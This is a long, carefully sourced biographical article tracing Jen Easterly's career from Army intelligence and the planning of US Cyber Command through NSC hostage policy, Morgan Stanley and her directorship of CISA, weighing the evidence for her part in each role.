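# Jen Easterly: career from Army intelligence officer to CISA Director and after

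## Army intelligence and the founding of US Cyber Command, 1990–2011

Jen Easterly is a retired US Army intelligence officer who directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defense agency, from July 2021 to January 2025. She is now chief executive of RSAC, the company that runs the annual RSA security conference in San Francisco, an appointment that Security Boulevard's *RSAC Stands Tall Appointing a True Leader, Jen Easterly as CEO* (2026) reported in January 2026. Her posts, in order:

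- 1990: graduates from the US Military Academy at West Point, then studies at Oxford
- 1990s and early 2000s: Army intelligence postings, and a period teaching at West Point
- 2002–2004: National Security Council staff, working for Condoleezza Rice
- 2004–2006: staff posts in the 704th Military Intelligence Brigade
- About 2006–2008: National Security Agency posts, including Baghdad
- July 2008–July 2010: commander, Army Network Warfare Battalion
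- 2009–2010: member of the team that planned US Cyber Command
- 2010–2011: cyber adviser for the National Security Agency in Kabul
- May 2011–October 2013: Deputy for Counterterrorism, National Security Agency
- October 2013–February 2016: senior director for counterterrorism, National Security Council
- February 2017–2021: Morgan Stanley
- July 2021–January 2025: director of CISA
- July 2025: a chair at West Point, which the Army Secretary withdrew the same day
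- January 2026 to the present: chief executive of RSAC

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and secures sensitive government systems. US Cyber Command, headquartered beside the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland, directs military operations in computer networks. The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates foreign, defense and counterterrorism policy for the president. CISA, which Congress created in 2018, protects federal civilian networks and helps companies and local governments protect critical infrastructure such as power, water and pipelines.

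### From West Point to Baghdad

Easterly came to computer networks from the social sciences rather than engineering. She earned a degree in international relations at West Point and a master's in politics, philosophy and economics at Pembroke College, Oxford, as a Rhodes Scholar. She later returned to West Point as an assistant professor of social sciences. Her official biography (CISA, 2023) lists Army tours in Haiti, the Balkans, Iraq and Afghanistan, and two Bronze Stars.

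Easterly came to cyber operations through signals intelligence, which is drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. According to *Army Cyber Corps* (Anderson, 2025), a history by the Army cyber branch's historian, the intelligence agencies came to treat operations inside foreign computer networks as another form of signals intelligence during the 1990s. The Army therefore developed its early hackers within its signals intelligence brigade, the 704th. Easterly joined that brigade in 2004 and served as a battalion executive officer and the brigade's operations officer.

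Before that, from 2002 to 2004, she worked at the White House for Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser. Some accounts call her Rice's executive assistant, but the Blavatnik School of Government's *Jen Easterly*, a biography from the Oxford school where she is a visiting fellow, gives her title as "Senior Policy Advisor". An executive assistant mostly manages an official's time and paperwork, whereas a policy adviser is supposed to shape decisions, and she may well have done some of both. CISA lists two White House tours but gives a title only for the later one.

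The NSA then sent her to Baghdad as chief of its cryptologic services group, which supported the forces there. InformationWeek's *Four Horsemen of Cyber Reunite at the RSA Conference* (2024) reports her account of the agency's work in Iraq. In 2006 and 2007, insurgents were killing soldiers and civilians with roadside bombs, and General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, wanted the agency to help troops directly. The NSA sent military and civilian officers into the field with the brigades. They also had to set up a classified system, first called RT10 and later the Real-Time Regional Gateway.

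Easterly said the system matched insurgents' satellite and cell phone traffic with reports from troops on the ground, which let analysts identify members of a bomb-making network in hours or minutes instead of days or weeks. She said the work helped ground troops and special operations forces take thousands of insurgents off the battlefield, a number that rests on her recollection. Her account is good evidence that she worked close to the system, but she described a team's achievement, so it doesn't establish how much of the work was hers.

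She also held a senior post in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, which gives no dates. Just before her next Army command, she was the NSA director's fellow. Alexander was still the director and would soon need officers to plan US Cyber Command.

### The Army Network Warfare Battalion

The Army activated the Army Network Warfare Battalion (Provisional) at Fort Meade on 2 July 2008, with Lieutenant Colonel Easterly as its commander. According to the Army's announcement, carried by DefenceTalk, the battalion was to provide everything from tactical support for brigade combat teams in Iraq to strategic support for the other services, joint commanders and civilian agencies. The announcement gave few details of this support and focused mostly on threats to American networks.

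*Vanguard “America’s pioneers in cyberspace” changes command* (Stover, 2020), a later article from the unit's current parent brigade, describes the unit more plainly as the Army's first battalion for offensive cyberspace operations, meaning operations in an adversary's networks. Guarding the Army's own networks was chiefly the job of the Signal Corps and its parent command.

Easterly's biographies usually credit her with creating the Army's first cyber battalion as well as commanding it. CISA describes her as "responsible for standing up" the battalion, and Representative Mike Gallagher said much the same when he introduced her at her 2021 confirmation hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Nominations of Robin Carnahan, Jen Easterly, and John C. Inglis*, 2022). The Blavatnik School of Government says she "built and led" the battalion.

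These phrases look generous given the unit's history. The 704th Brigade formed a small cyber warfare group in 1995, and in 1998 one company of its 742nd Military Intelligence Battalion took on computer network operations. Detachment Meade grew out of this work in 2000, with about three dozen soldiers. By 2008, Anderson writes, the battalion had close to 200 members. Stover traces the unit back only to the company's establishment in June 2000, but by either account the Army had been running this kind of unit for at least eight years when Easterly took over.

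Major General David Lacquement, who headed Army intelligence and security, also said at the ceremony that the activation centralized the Army's existing network operations. The announcement called Colonel George Franz, the outgoing commander of the 704th Brigade, "a driving force behind the establishment of the new battalion". Easterly had been the brigade's operations officer two years earlier and could have helped with the preparations, but neither the announcement nor Anderson mentions her having a role.

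The phrase "stood up" is partly justified. The battalion began as a provisional one, which in Army usage is a temporary organization put together from people already on hand. In 2009, with Easterly in command, the Army redesignated it the 744th Military Intelligence Battalion. Turning a provisional unit into a lasting one is much of what soldiers mean by standing a unit up, so the officer in command during that change can fairly be said to have done it. But Easterly cannot fairly be credited with conceiving the unit or building it from nothing. Lawfare's *Jen Easterly*, a later biography, says only that she "commanded the Army's first cyber battalion", which the evidence supports.

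The unit continued under other names after she left command. On 1 October 2011 it became the 781st Military Intelligence Battalion (Cyber), part of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade. It is the brigade's oldest battalion.

Easterly drew on the experience in an article she published in July 2010, as her command ended, with Lieutenant Colonel Gregory Conti, a computer scientist who ran West Point's Cyber Security Research Center. *Recruiting, Development, and Retention of Cyber Warriors Despite an Inhospitable Culture* argued that the Pentagon had endorsed a cyber command, but the culture of the fighting forces mostly did not support one. Conti and Easterly wrote that the military would have to change how it thought about networks and managed the people who understood them, or risk a large bureaucracy of marginally effective staff, "a 'Cyber Command' in name only".

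The Army was not persuaded at the time. General Martin Dempsey, then in charge of its training and doctrine, had advised in 2009 against a separate cyber career, preferring to leave offense to military intelligence and defense to the Signal Corps. The problem with this, according to Anderson, was that cyber training took so long that people had often been at a post for more than two years by the time they finished, and the Army then moved them elsewhere. In February 2013 General Robert Cone publicly called for a cyber school and a career field, and the Army created its Cyber Corps in September 2014. The article was right about the problem, and early, but it would be too much to say that it caused the change. Anderson mentions it as one of several pieces by Conti, who later drafted a full career plan for cyber officers with two West Point colleagues.

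### The infected drive and the four planners

The battalion had already been active for a few months when, in 2008, the Defense Department found an infected flash drive in Afghanistan and malware on its networks, including classified ones. US Central Command was using these networks to fight its wars. The discovery led to the creation of US Cyber Command, and the response to it was called Operation Buckshot Yankee.

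At the RSA Conference in March 2026, Alexander said that a five-person team found 1,500 pieces of Russian malware on a classified system in October 2008, and that the breach was contained and patched within 42 hours (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Stephen Davis, an Air Force officer who helped plan the new command, remembered senior people asking how many computers the department had on its secret-level network and nobody being able to tell them. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure in under two days that a network of unknown size was clean, so the 42 hours may refer to a narrower fix.

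By contrast, Paul Nakasone, an Army officer who later ran both the NSA and Cyber Command, said that the NSA had been able to detect the intrusion and deal with it, and that this led Alexander to think about what cyber forces the department needed.

The existing arrangement made little use of that ability. U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* traces the arrangement to 2004, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld split a single task force for network operations in two. The Joint Task Force–Global Network Operations defended the military's networks, and the Joint Functional Component Command–Network Warfare planned offensive operations. Both answered to US Strategic Command.

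Alexander's planners were Easterly, Nakasone, Davis and a Navy officer, Timothy (T.J.) White. They became known as the Four Horsemen. Accounts of how the group began differ. At a 2024 reunion panel reported by MeriTalk, Easterly said Alexander brought the four together as an "implementation team" to set up the command. White, on the same panel, remembered a small group in Alexander's office pitching a vision that the general then took up, and said the command's founding ceremony came fifteen months later. The ceremony was in May 2010, which would put the pitch around February 2009, some four months before the Pentagon ordered the command's creation. Both accounts can be true if the brainstorming came first and the formal assignment followed.

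On 23 June 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, subordinate to Strategic Command.

The first task was to reunite the two halves that had been split in 2004. Part of this was a physical move. The defensive task force ran a round-the-clock watch center in Arlington, Virginia, and its people and duties had to move to Fort Meade without interrupting the networks they were watching. *Building a New Command in Cyberspace* (Alexander, 2011) describes combining the two organizations into one staff between October 2009 and May 2010, then opening a joint operations center and closing the one in Arlington.

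The other question was who should be in charge. A single officer was to lead both the NSA and the command, which would share a site. Alexander, who held that dual role himself, argued that the command needed the NSA's infrastructure and expertise and that sharing a site let the government get the most from both. The 2008 breach gives his argument some support, since the NSA had found the way to deal with the malware.

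Gates had wanted the command to begin work in October 2009. The start slipped to 21 May 2010 because the Senate did not confirm Alexander as commander until that month.

### How ready the command was

Full operational capability, the military's term for a unit that can carry out all its assigned missions, was due by October 2010, which gave the command five months instead of the planned twelve. On 21 September General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command and so Alexander's superior, advised Gates to wait. In a memorandum that has since been declassified, U.S. Strategic Command's *Full Operational Capability (FOC) of US Cyber Command (USCYBERCOM)* (2010), Chilton accepted that the headquarters staff was ready. But he wrote that Alexander still lacked the authorities he needed to operate and defend the networks, and that there were too few cyber forces to plan defensive operations,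 carry out offensive ones or support regional commanders.

According to Alexander, the command still reached full capability on 31 October, less than six weeks after the memorandum. The U.S. Department of Defense announced it on 3 November in *Cyber Command Achieves Full Operational Capability* (2010).

By then Alexander could point to results, including a working operations center and teams deployed in support of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But Chilton's concern about the number of people held up well. Alexander projected a workforce of 931 for the 2012 fiscal year, about half of it civilian, on a budget of $159 million. The larger force that was to do much of the command's work, 133 teams with a planned strength of almost 6,200, was not authorized until 2012 and reached full capability in 2018, according to U.S. Cyber Command. Conti and Easterly, one of them a planner for the command,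 had warned about staffing two months before Chilton did, though they worried more about the quality of the people than the number.

Easterly's own contribution to the command is harder to determine. She was a lieutenant colonel and one of four planners. Gates ordered the command's creation, and Alexander chose the team and led the command. The MeriTalk and InformationWeek reports of the 2024 panel do not attribute any part of the design to a particular planner. The dates suggest that planning was not her only job, since she commanded the battalion until July 2010, two months after the launch. CISA calls her role "instrumental", which is hard to verify, but Lawfare's statement that she "helped create" the command is well supported.

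In her 2024 account, Easterly talked mostly about how the team worked. She said she had learned to give people authority and cut through bureaucracy, and that the group's motto, "no drama, no ego", still shaped how she ran organizations. By then she was running CISA and dealing regularly with Nakasone's old agencies, so the friendships from 2009 were also of some practical use.

### Kabul and retirement

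By late July 2010 Easterly had handed over the battalion and joined the Commander's Action Group, a staff group at Cyber Command. She then served in Kabul as a cyber adviser for the NSA into 2011. Little about her work there is public.

Easterly retired from the Army as a lieutenant colonel, but the date is uncertain. Some accounts say 2010, twenty years after she graduated from West Point, which looks too early. CISA credits her with "more than twenty years" of service and counts Afghanistan among her Army tours. The only Afghan posting in accounts of her career is the one in Kabul, which would put her in the Army until 2011 or close to it. Her name was also on an Army list for promotion to colonel in 2012, when she was already the NSA's Deputy for Counterterrorism. Serving officers do work at the NSA, so she may have started that job before she left the Army. InformationWeek calls her a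 retired colonel, perhaps because of that list or because soldiers address a lieutenant colonel as "colonel".

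## Counterterrorism, hostage policy and Morgan Stanley, 2011–2021

Easterly became the NSA's Deputy for Counterterrorism in May 2011. Chris Inglis then held the much bigger job of deputy director of the whole agency, which some biographies mistakenly attribute to her. Inglis testified beside her at her 2021 confirmation hearing.

Easterly does not seem to have headed the NSA's counterterrorism work either. John Mulligan was responsible for the agency's overall counterterrorism program from August 2011 to February 2015, according to *Deputy Director John Mulligan*, a biography from the University of Notre Dame's Keough School. Easterly was probably a deputy in that program.

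Representative Mike Gallagher told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that Easterly had led operations to detect and disrupt terrorist attacks on the United States and its allies. Most other details of the job are not public, including which plots she worked on and how well the work went.

In a 2018 interview, the French-American Foundation's *Jennifer Easterly*, she said she had served on active duty for nearly 22 years. Counted from 1990, that service ended in late 2011 or early 2012, so her first months in the job probably overlapped with her last in the Army.

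### The White House and the Islamic State

In October 2013 Easterly moved to the NSC staff as special assistant to the president and senior director for counterterrorism. She had worked at the White House a decade earlier, under Condoleezza Rice. A senior director runs a staff office that covers one subject and cannot give orders to the CIA or the FBI. She mostly worked to get agencies to agree on policy, and took what they couldn't settle to the Deputies Committee, a group of the agencies' second-ranking officials. Lisa Monaco, President Barack Obama's homeland security and counterterrorism adviser, chaired the committee when it dealt with counterterrorism.

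Within a year the Islamic State had overrun large parts of Iraq and Syria. White House staff came to call this period "the tragic summer of 2014", according to The Columbian's *U.S. adjusts policy on hostages, their families*. The group held at least four Americans in Syria, and Obama's advisers knew that any military action would endanger them. The Islamic State murdered the journalists James Foley and Steven Sotloff and the aid worker Peter Kassig. Another aid worker, Kayla Mueller, died in captivity in early 2015.

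Al-Qaeda was holding Americans too. Its Yemeni branch killed the journalist Luke Somers in December 2014 as Navy SEALs tried to rescue him, and a month later a CIA drone strike in Pakistan accidentally killed the aid worker Warren Weinstein, as ABC News reported. In all, six American hostages died in seven months.

### The 2015 hostage policy review

The families were angry with their own government as well as with the captors. Loertscher collected their complaints in *Bringing Americans Home*, a 2019 study for the James W. Foley Legacy Foundation, which Foley's mother, Diane, started in 2014. Families often could not find out who was handling their case, and some said officials had told them to "go away". One relative remembered a senior State Department official trying several times to end a meeting because of a sporting event.

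They were also afraid of prosecution. Paying a ransom to a terrorist group can count as material support for terrorism, which is a crime. Foley's parents said officials had threatened the family over it, according to ABC News.

The Congressional Research Service (2015) noted media reports that a counterterrorism director at the NSC had given families at least one of these warnings. A director ranks below a senior director, so this was probably not Easterly, but it may have been someone on her staff, since her office handled hostage policy. This means the office running the review was close to some of the conduct that had led to it, though it does not establish that Easterly knew of the warnings or approved them.

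Several people could be said to have led the review. Lieutenant General Bennet Sacolick, of the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), headed the interagency team that interviewed former hostages and families, and whose findings and recommendations shaped the new policy. Easterly wrote in a foreword to Loertscher's study that she and her staff had the task of leading "the policy process governing the review", which in practice means turning findings into decisions that the agencies and the president will accept. White House press secretary Josh Earnest credited Monaco, who was senior to Easterly, with leading the broader effort (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest*, 2015).

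The review was supposed to take 90 days and took close to a year, according to Rob Saale, who later directed one of the bodies it created and gave an interview to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Obama announced the results on 24 June 2015. Presidential Policy Directive 30 set out the policy, and Executive Order 13698 reorganized the government to carry it out. The main changes, most of them listed in the White House's *U.S. Government Hostage Policy* (2015), were:

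- **Hostage Recovery Fusion Cell:** a full-time team from the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the Defense, State, Justice and Treasury departments. It writes a recovery plan for each hostage, and a family engagement coordinator works with the relatives.
- **Hostage Response Group:** a weekly meeting of senior officials at the NSC, which reviews the cell's strategies and recommends options to the president.
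- **Special Presidential Envoy for Hostage Affairs:** a senior diplomat at the State Department. Monaco (2015) announced the first, James O'Brien, that August.
- **Issue manager for hostage affairs:** an intelligence official who makes sure that hostage cases get enough attention from the intelligence agencies.

Saale describes the response group's chair as the president's senior counterterrorism adviser at the NSC. This appears to refer to Easterly's post, because the group reported to the committee that Monaco chaired. If so, Easterly ran the group for its first months.

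The directive also clarified that officials could communicate with hostage-takers directly and help families do the same. Obama said that the government would not prosecute families for paying ransoms. FBI officials had been saying this in private for years, according to The World's *Obama's new hostage policy will help families, may not free captives* (2016), so only the president's public promise was new. The law on material support did not change, and Loertscher found in 2018 that some families were still confused about what they could do.

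The US government kept its rule against making concessions to hostage-takers. It usually argues that ransoms fund terrorism and encourage more kidnapping. But some European governments did pay, and critics doubted that better organization would free many Americans while they did. The critics seem right about captors who mainly wanted money. A fusion cell can find a hostage sooner or keep a family from making a mistake, but it cannot pay a kidnapper who demands a ransom from the government.

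### Easterly's part and the Foley award

The Foley Foundation gave Easterly its American Hostage Freedom Award in June 2018. In the announcement, Diane Foley said that Easterly "pushed for a governmental review" after the murders and that her efforts led to the directive (Foley Foundation, 2018). Gallagher told the Senate committee that Easterly had led the development and coordination of hostage policy.

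Easterly described her role more modestly, telling the French-American Foundation that Obama had asked for the review and that she had "the privilege to help coordinate" it. Both accounts could be true, since presidents often order reviews that their staff have urged. But award announcements tend to flatter their recipients, and Saale credits Diane Foley herself with leading the campaign over how the government treated hostages' families.

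There is good evidence that her office did a large share of the work. Two days after the announcement, Obama called Easterly and her team into the Oval Office to thank them, on the same day he flew to Charleston to speak at a memorial for nine murdered churchgoers. It is fair to say she ran the White House side of the review. Sacolick's team did much of the investigating, and the families applied the pressure and provided much of the evidence.

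### How the reforms have worked

In September 2016, the NCTC reported "significant progress" under the new system and general satisfaction among the families and officials it interviewed, but warned that the gains could disappear without steady attention from senior officials. Only eight of the 20 former hostages and families it invited to take part responded.

Loertscher's study, the first from outside government, drew on interviews with 27 people connected to 18 cases. Families who had dealt with the new system said they got more frequent and more accurate briefings, and most welcomed the fusion cell as a single place to go. But they complained that the Defense Department was sending fewer people to the cell and that the envoy's post had been empty for a time.

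This is encouraging but thin evidence. Only six of the 27 had hostage cases open after the directive took effect, and only one of those cases began after it. Easterly also had ties to the study. She wrote the foreword, advised Loertscher, and sat on the foundation's hostage advisory group, as did O'Brien and Saale.

In 2020 Congress wrote the main structure into law through the Robert Levinson Hostage Recovery and Hostage-Taking Accountability Act. The system has therefore outlasted the administration that built it, which an executive order alone could not have guaranteed.

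It is harder to tell whether the system brings more people home. Richards (2026) writes in *2025 Hostage and Wrongful Detainee Landscape*, another Foley Foundation report, that it has secured the freedom of 179 Americans since 2015. In 2025 alone, 34 came home, the most in 22 years. But Richards does not set out to evaluate the policy, and the totals don't show how many of these people would have been freed under the old arrangements.

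Militant groups have also kidnapped fewer Americans, an average of seven a year between 2012 and 2022, down from 12 in the previous decade, according to Michigan Public's *Wrongful detentions of Americans by foreign powers are fast rising* (2022). The foundation's researchers attributed the decline to the pandemic and to terrorist groups' loss of territory, and expected neither to last.

The 2015 directive mostly left out what is now the larger problem, the wrongful detention of Americans by foreign governments. It does not apply when a foreign government confirms that it is holding an American. The State Department leads on those cases and may ask the fusion cell for help. Loertscher found that these detainees' families often got less attention and information than hostages' families. Richards counted 74 Americans in captivity at some point in 2025, of whom 66 were wrongfully detained by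 governments and eight were hostages. Of the 34 releases, 15 came through prisoner exchanges, a kind of deal that the no-concessions rule was meant to deny to terrorists.

The Levinson Act gave the State Department 11 criteria for deciding whether a detention is wrongful, a finding that makes travel money, medical care and the envoy's help available. Michigan Public (2024) reported that families found the process opaque. The Foley Foundation's *Bringing Americans Home* (2025), based on 35 interviews, still found structural and policy problems that delayed releases.

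It would be unfair to blame Easterly's team for all of this. They were responding to a series of murders by terrorists, and later officials could extend what they built to other captives. Still, families of people in foreign prisons had to wait years for comparable help.

### From the White House to Morgan Stanley

Easterly said she and her team spent much of their last year at the White House on a strategy to stop terrorists from using technology to recruit and radicalize people. In 2018 she still thought there was much to do. By then she worried more about a future, more technically skilled group that could attack power systems, air traffic control or banks, though she did not believe any terrorist group could do so yet.

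By one account she left the NSC in February 2016, and it is unclear what she did before joining Morgan Stanley in February 2017. She held a fellowship at New America, a Washington think tank, but probably later, since the fairly full list of fellowships in her 2018 Foley biography doesn't include it. In June 2021 she told the Senate committee that she had spent 27 years in public service and four and a half in the private sector. Counting forward from 1990 or back from the hearing puts the move at around the start of 2017, so she may have stayed in government for most of the missing year, but the numbers are rounded and this is weak evidence.

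Morgan Stanley hired Easterly to build and run its Cybersecurity Fusion Center. A fusion center puts the people who study attackers, watch the networks and respond to break-ins on one team, so they can act on a warning without passing it through several departments. The Hostage Recovery Fusion Cell applied much the same idea to kidnappings. Easterly said hiring was one of her main difficulties because there were more cybersecurity jobs than qualified people. She and Conti had warned the Army about a similar problem in 2010.

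Her job grew in December 2019, when the bank set up a Fusion Resilience Center under her. Resilience means keeping the business running through any serious disruption, whether from hackers, computer failures or hurricanes. In a 2021 article for The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, Easterly wrote that the new center brought together groups from eight countries, including the business continuity, disaster recovery and intelligence teams and the command center that handled technology failures.

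In her welcome message to the staff on 13 December 2019, Easterly listed pandemics among the unlikely events they should prepare for. In late January 2020 the center started daily calls on the coronavirus with 15 managers, and these grew to include more than a hundred. On 13 March the bank told everyone who could work from home to do so, and within a little over two weeks more than 90% of the firm was working remotely.

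The early calls were good preparation, and the speed of the move is impressive. But other large banks also sent most of their office staff home that month, and the account of the center's role comes from Easterly herself. There is even less evidence about the cyber defense work, since banks seldom publish the attacks they stop.

### The Solarium Commission and the Biden transition

While at the bank, Easterly also served on the red team of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created in 2018 to devise a national cyber policy. The commission's members came from Congress, the executive branch and the private sector. A red team looks for weaknesses in a plan by arguing against it or playing the adversary. Gallagher, who chaired the commission with Senator Angus King, called her "a critical member" when introducing her to the senators who would vote on her nomination, but he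 gave no example of anything she had changed.

The commission concluded that CISA was the most important agency for securing federal networks and for working with companies to protect critical infrastructure. Easterly therefore knew the case for a stronger CISA well before she had any prospect of running it.

She may have contributed more directly to the incoming administration's plans. A biography from her last months at Morgan Stanley lists her as Cyber Policy Lead for the Biden-Harris transition team. The claim is plausible, but it rests on that biography, and Gallagher did not mention the role when he reviewed her career for the committee. Her recommendations to the transition are not public. President Joe Biden nominated her to direct CISA in April 2021.

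## Directing CISA, 2021–2025

CISA had been without a permanent director for eight months when Easterly took over. President Donald Trump fired its first director, Chris Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs publicly vouched for the security of that year's election. Brandon Wales, a career official, ran the agency in the meantime.

In December 2020, investigators found that Russian intelligence had inserted malicious code into an update for network management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers used it to get into at least nine federal agencies. CISA's detection system missed the intrusions. In May 2021, a criminal gang infected the business network of Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays. The company shut down the East Coast's largest fuel pipeline for several days.

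### Confirmation and powers

At her hearing on 10 June 2021, Easterly told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the country remained "at great risk of a catastrophic cyber attack". She called CISA the "quarterback" of federal cyber defense and said the coach would be the National Cyber Director, a new White House post for which Biden had nominated Inglis.

Senator Rick Scott of Florida then held up her nomination, along with those of other Homeland Security officials, to press Biden or Vice President Kamala Harris to visit the Mexican border. Harris visited the border in late June, and the Senate confirmed Easterly by voice vote on 12 July.

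The quarterback comparison somewhat overstates CISA's authority, because most of the organizations it works with don't have to follow its instructions. CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, but not to the military, the intelligence services or the companies that own most critical infrastructure. It offers those companies warnings, advice and free security tests, all of which they can ignore. "We're a voluntary agency at the end of the day," Easterly said at an April 2023 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *CISA 2025* (2023).

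There were a few exceptions. CISA regulated security at high-risk chemical plants until Congress let that program lapse in July 2023. It could also issue subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable systems and warn them.

In *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2021), her written testimony to the Senate that September, Easterly pointed out that no single federal rule required victims to report cyber incidents. She wanted reporting to be mandatory, ideally within 24 hours of detection, and enforced through penalties or other means. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once CISA had written the detailed rule.

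The incident-reporting rule was still unfinished when Easterly's term ended. She told a House hearing in 2023 that it would be final in September 2025, and Representative Yvette Clarke replied, "Yikes." CISA published a draft in spring 2024 and later postponed the final version to 2026. The delay made it harder to judge CISA's work as well as to defend networks. Easterly said at the 2023 hearing that any claim about attacks going up or down was "completely anecdotal" without incident reports, so nobody could use national figures to show that her agency was reducing attacks.

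The agency's budget grew from about $2 billion in the 2021 fiscal year to about $2.9 billion in 2025. Its workforce grew by nearly 1,000 in the roughly two years to April 2023, and it had more than 3,000 employees when Easterly's term ended. A special hiring system for cyber experts, which had taken about seven years to prepare, contributed less than its designers had hoped. It had brought in only around 80 people by April 2023, though Easterly praised their quality. She also said she was content for people to leave after three to five years for a hospital or a power company, a more relaxed view of retention than she and Conti had taken of the Army in 2010.

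### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and Log4j

Easterly launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021, less than a month after her confirmation. Congress had authorized a joint office for cyber planning, and she made it a standing partnership with industry. Its government members included the NSA, the FBI and US Cyber Command. Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and the security firm CrowdStrike were among the first companies to join.

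The reasoning behind the JCDC was close to that behind her fusion center at Morgan Stanley. Technology companies often see an attack first because it crosses their networks or hits their customers. Agencies may know who is behind it and what else the attackers have done. If both already have a plan and a way to talk, they can act before the attack spreads. But Easterly had managed the people in the bank's center, whereas the companies in the JCDC competed with one another and could leave whenever they liked.

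The first big test came four months later, in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free piece of software that programs written in the Java language use to keep a log of events. An attacker could send a program a short line of text, in an ordinary field such as a username, and when Log4j recorded it, the program would fetch and run the attacker's code. Hundreds of millions of devices were probably vulnerable, and many owners did not know it because Log4j was built into products they had bought.

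On 17 December, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix or disconnect systems affected by the flaw within six days. For everyone else, it used the JCDC to exchange information with companies about who was exploiting the flaw and how, and it published a running list of affected products that outsiders could add to. The list was probably the most useful part for small organizations, which could look up their products instead of taking them apart to find the flaw.

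The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigates major incidents, reported in July 2022 that it knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. Its findings deserve some weight, although Easterly appointed its members and CISA provided staff support.

It is hard to say how much credit the JCDC deserves, because software companies had strong reasons of their own to hurry and the flaw was front-page news. The binding order also didn't get every server fixed on time. In November 2022, CISA and the FBI disclosed that hackers backed by the Iranian government had used the Log4j flaw to break into a federal agency's network that February, through a server the agency should have fixed before Christmas.

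By 2023, members of Congress who liked the JCDC were questioning its purpose. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the subcommittee's chairman, said industry witnesses wanted more openness about its mission and processes. Representative Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat, said companies kept asking how to join. He told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the JCDC had taken on open-source software and the protection of journalists and civil society groups, and that how it chose its subjects or partners was unclear.

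Easterly answered by giving the two congressmen a new strategy document. It defined the JCDC's two jobs as planning against the most serious threats and pooling information about current ones. She said partners' requests and the level of risk determined the agenda, which then included water, energy and open-source software in industrial systems. She also said every effort had measurable outcomes, but named none in her reply to Swalwell.

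Some companies continued to complain that they gave CISA more information than they got back, or that the JCDC had become too large for sensitive discussions. In 2024 CISA's own advisory committee urged it to set clearer membership criteria and concentrate on operations. That September the Homeland Security inspector general reported a related problem in an older CISA system that automatically exchanges technical warning signs. The volume exchanged had fallen 93% between 2020 and 2022. CISA accepted the inspector general's recommendations. The JCDC seems to have worked best in emergencies, when all the participants knew what they needed to discuss.

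Two more modest programs may have done as much good. In November 2021 CISA started a public catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers were already using. Federal civilian agencies had to fix each one by a deadline, often two weeks, and other organizations could use the list to decide what to fix first. The catalog had more than 1,200 entries when Easterly left. Through the other program, CISA took tips about ransomware that criminals had planted but not yet activated, and warned the victims, many of them schools and colleges.

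### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the US government, with several allies, publicly identified a group of Chinese state hackers in the networks of American critical infrastructure. Microsoft called the group Volt Typhoon. It got in through routers and other equipment at the edge of a network, then moved around using stolen passwords and administrative tools that were already installed. Security software mostly checks for malicious programs, so it often failed to detect the intrusion.

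Easterly had been worried about this kind of attack before the announcement. At the April hearing, she cited an intelligence assessment that China might disrupt US infrastructure in a conflict. She said prevention would be "very, very difficult" and that the country also had to be able to recover quickly.

On 31 January 2024 Easterly testified to the House committee on China, chaired by Gallagher, the congressman who had introduced her in 2021. Nakasone, who had helped plan Cyber Command with her, also testified. Her written statement, *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security* (2024), covered CISA's response to Chinese hacking. She said CISA teams had found and removed intrusions in several sectors, including aviation, water, energy and transportation, and that these were probably "the tip of the iceberg". The Washington Times (2024) reported that FBI Director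 Christopher Wray told the hearing the hackers were preparing to cause real-world harm if China decided the time had come.

A week later CISA and its partners reported that the hackers had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. The agencies inferred that the hackers meant to disrupt rather than spy, because some targets had little intelligence value and the hackers had looked for ways to reach the equipment that controls physical processes. China denied involvement. The inference is good but untested, because it concerns what the hackers would do in a war.

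CISA could not say how many networks the group had entered. It could search a private company's systems only with the company's agreement, and a utility with no security staff might never realize it needed to ask for a search. The FBI had removed the group's malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers, but the hackers could find other routers to use. Officials still considered the threat active when Easterly left office.

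Hackers also broke into CISA in January 2024, using flaws in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other agencies to protect themselves against Ivanti flaws. Between 23 and 26 January, an intruder was inside CISA's system for chemical plant security, which held plants' security plans and personal information about people with access to the plants. CISA found no evidence of theft but notified the people who might be affected, potentially more than 100,000. The breach was embarrassing, but it supported an argument Easterly had been making for a year, that even careful customers cannot make up for faulty products.

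### Secure by design

From early 2023, Easterly argued in articles, speeches and testimony that software makers should bear most of the burden of security, as carmakers do when they install seatbelts and airbags. She reasoned that buyers cannot tell by inspecting software whether it is safe, so companies compete on price, features and speed to market. Companies get little reward for spending more on security, and if they spend less, they can use their license terms to avoid paying for the damage. The costs fall on customers, including schools and small hospitals that cannot manage them.

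At the April 2023 hearing she gave the example of security logs, the records that help a customer see what an intruder did. Some cloud companies charged extra for them. That July Microsoft agreed to give customers more logs at no extra cost, after Chinese hackers had read government officials' email through its cloud service. The State Department had discovered the break-in with logs it paid for. CISA had pressed Microsoft to make the change, so persuasion had some effect, though it seems to have needed the scandal over the break-in as well.

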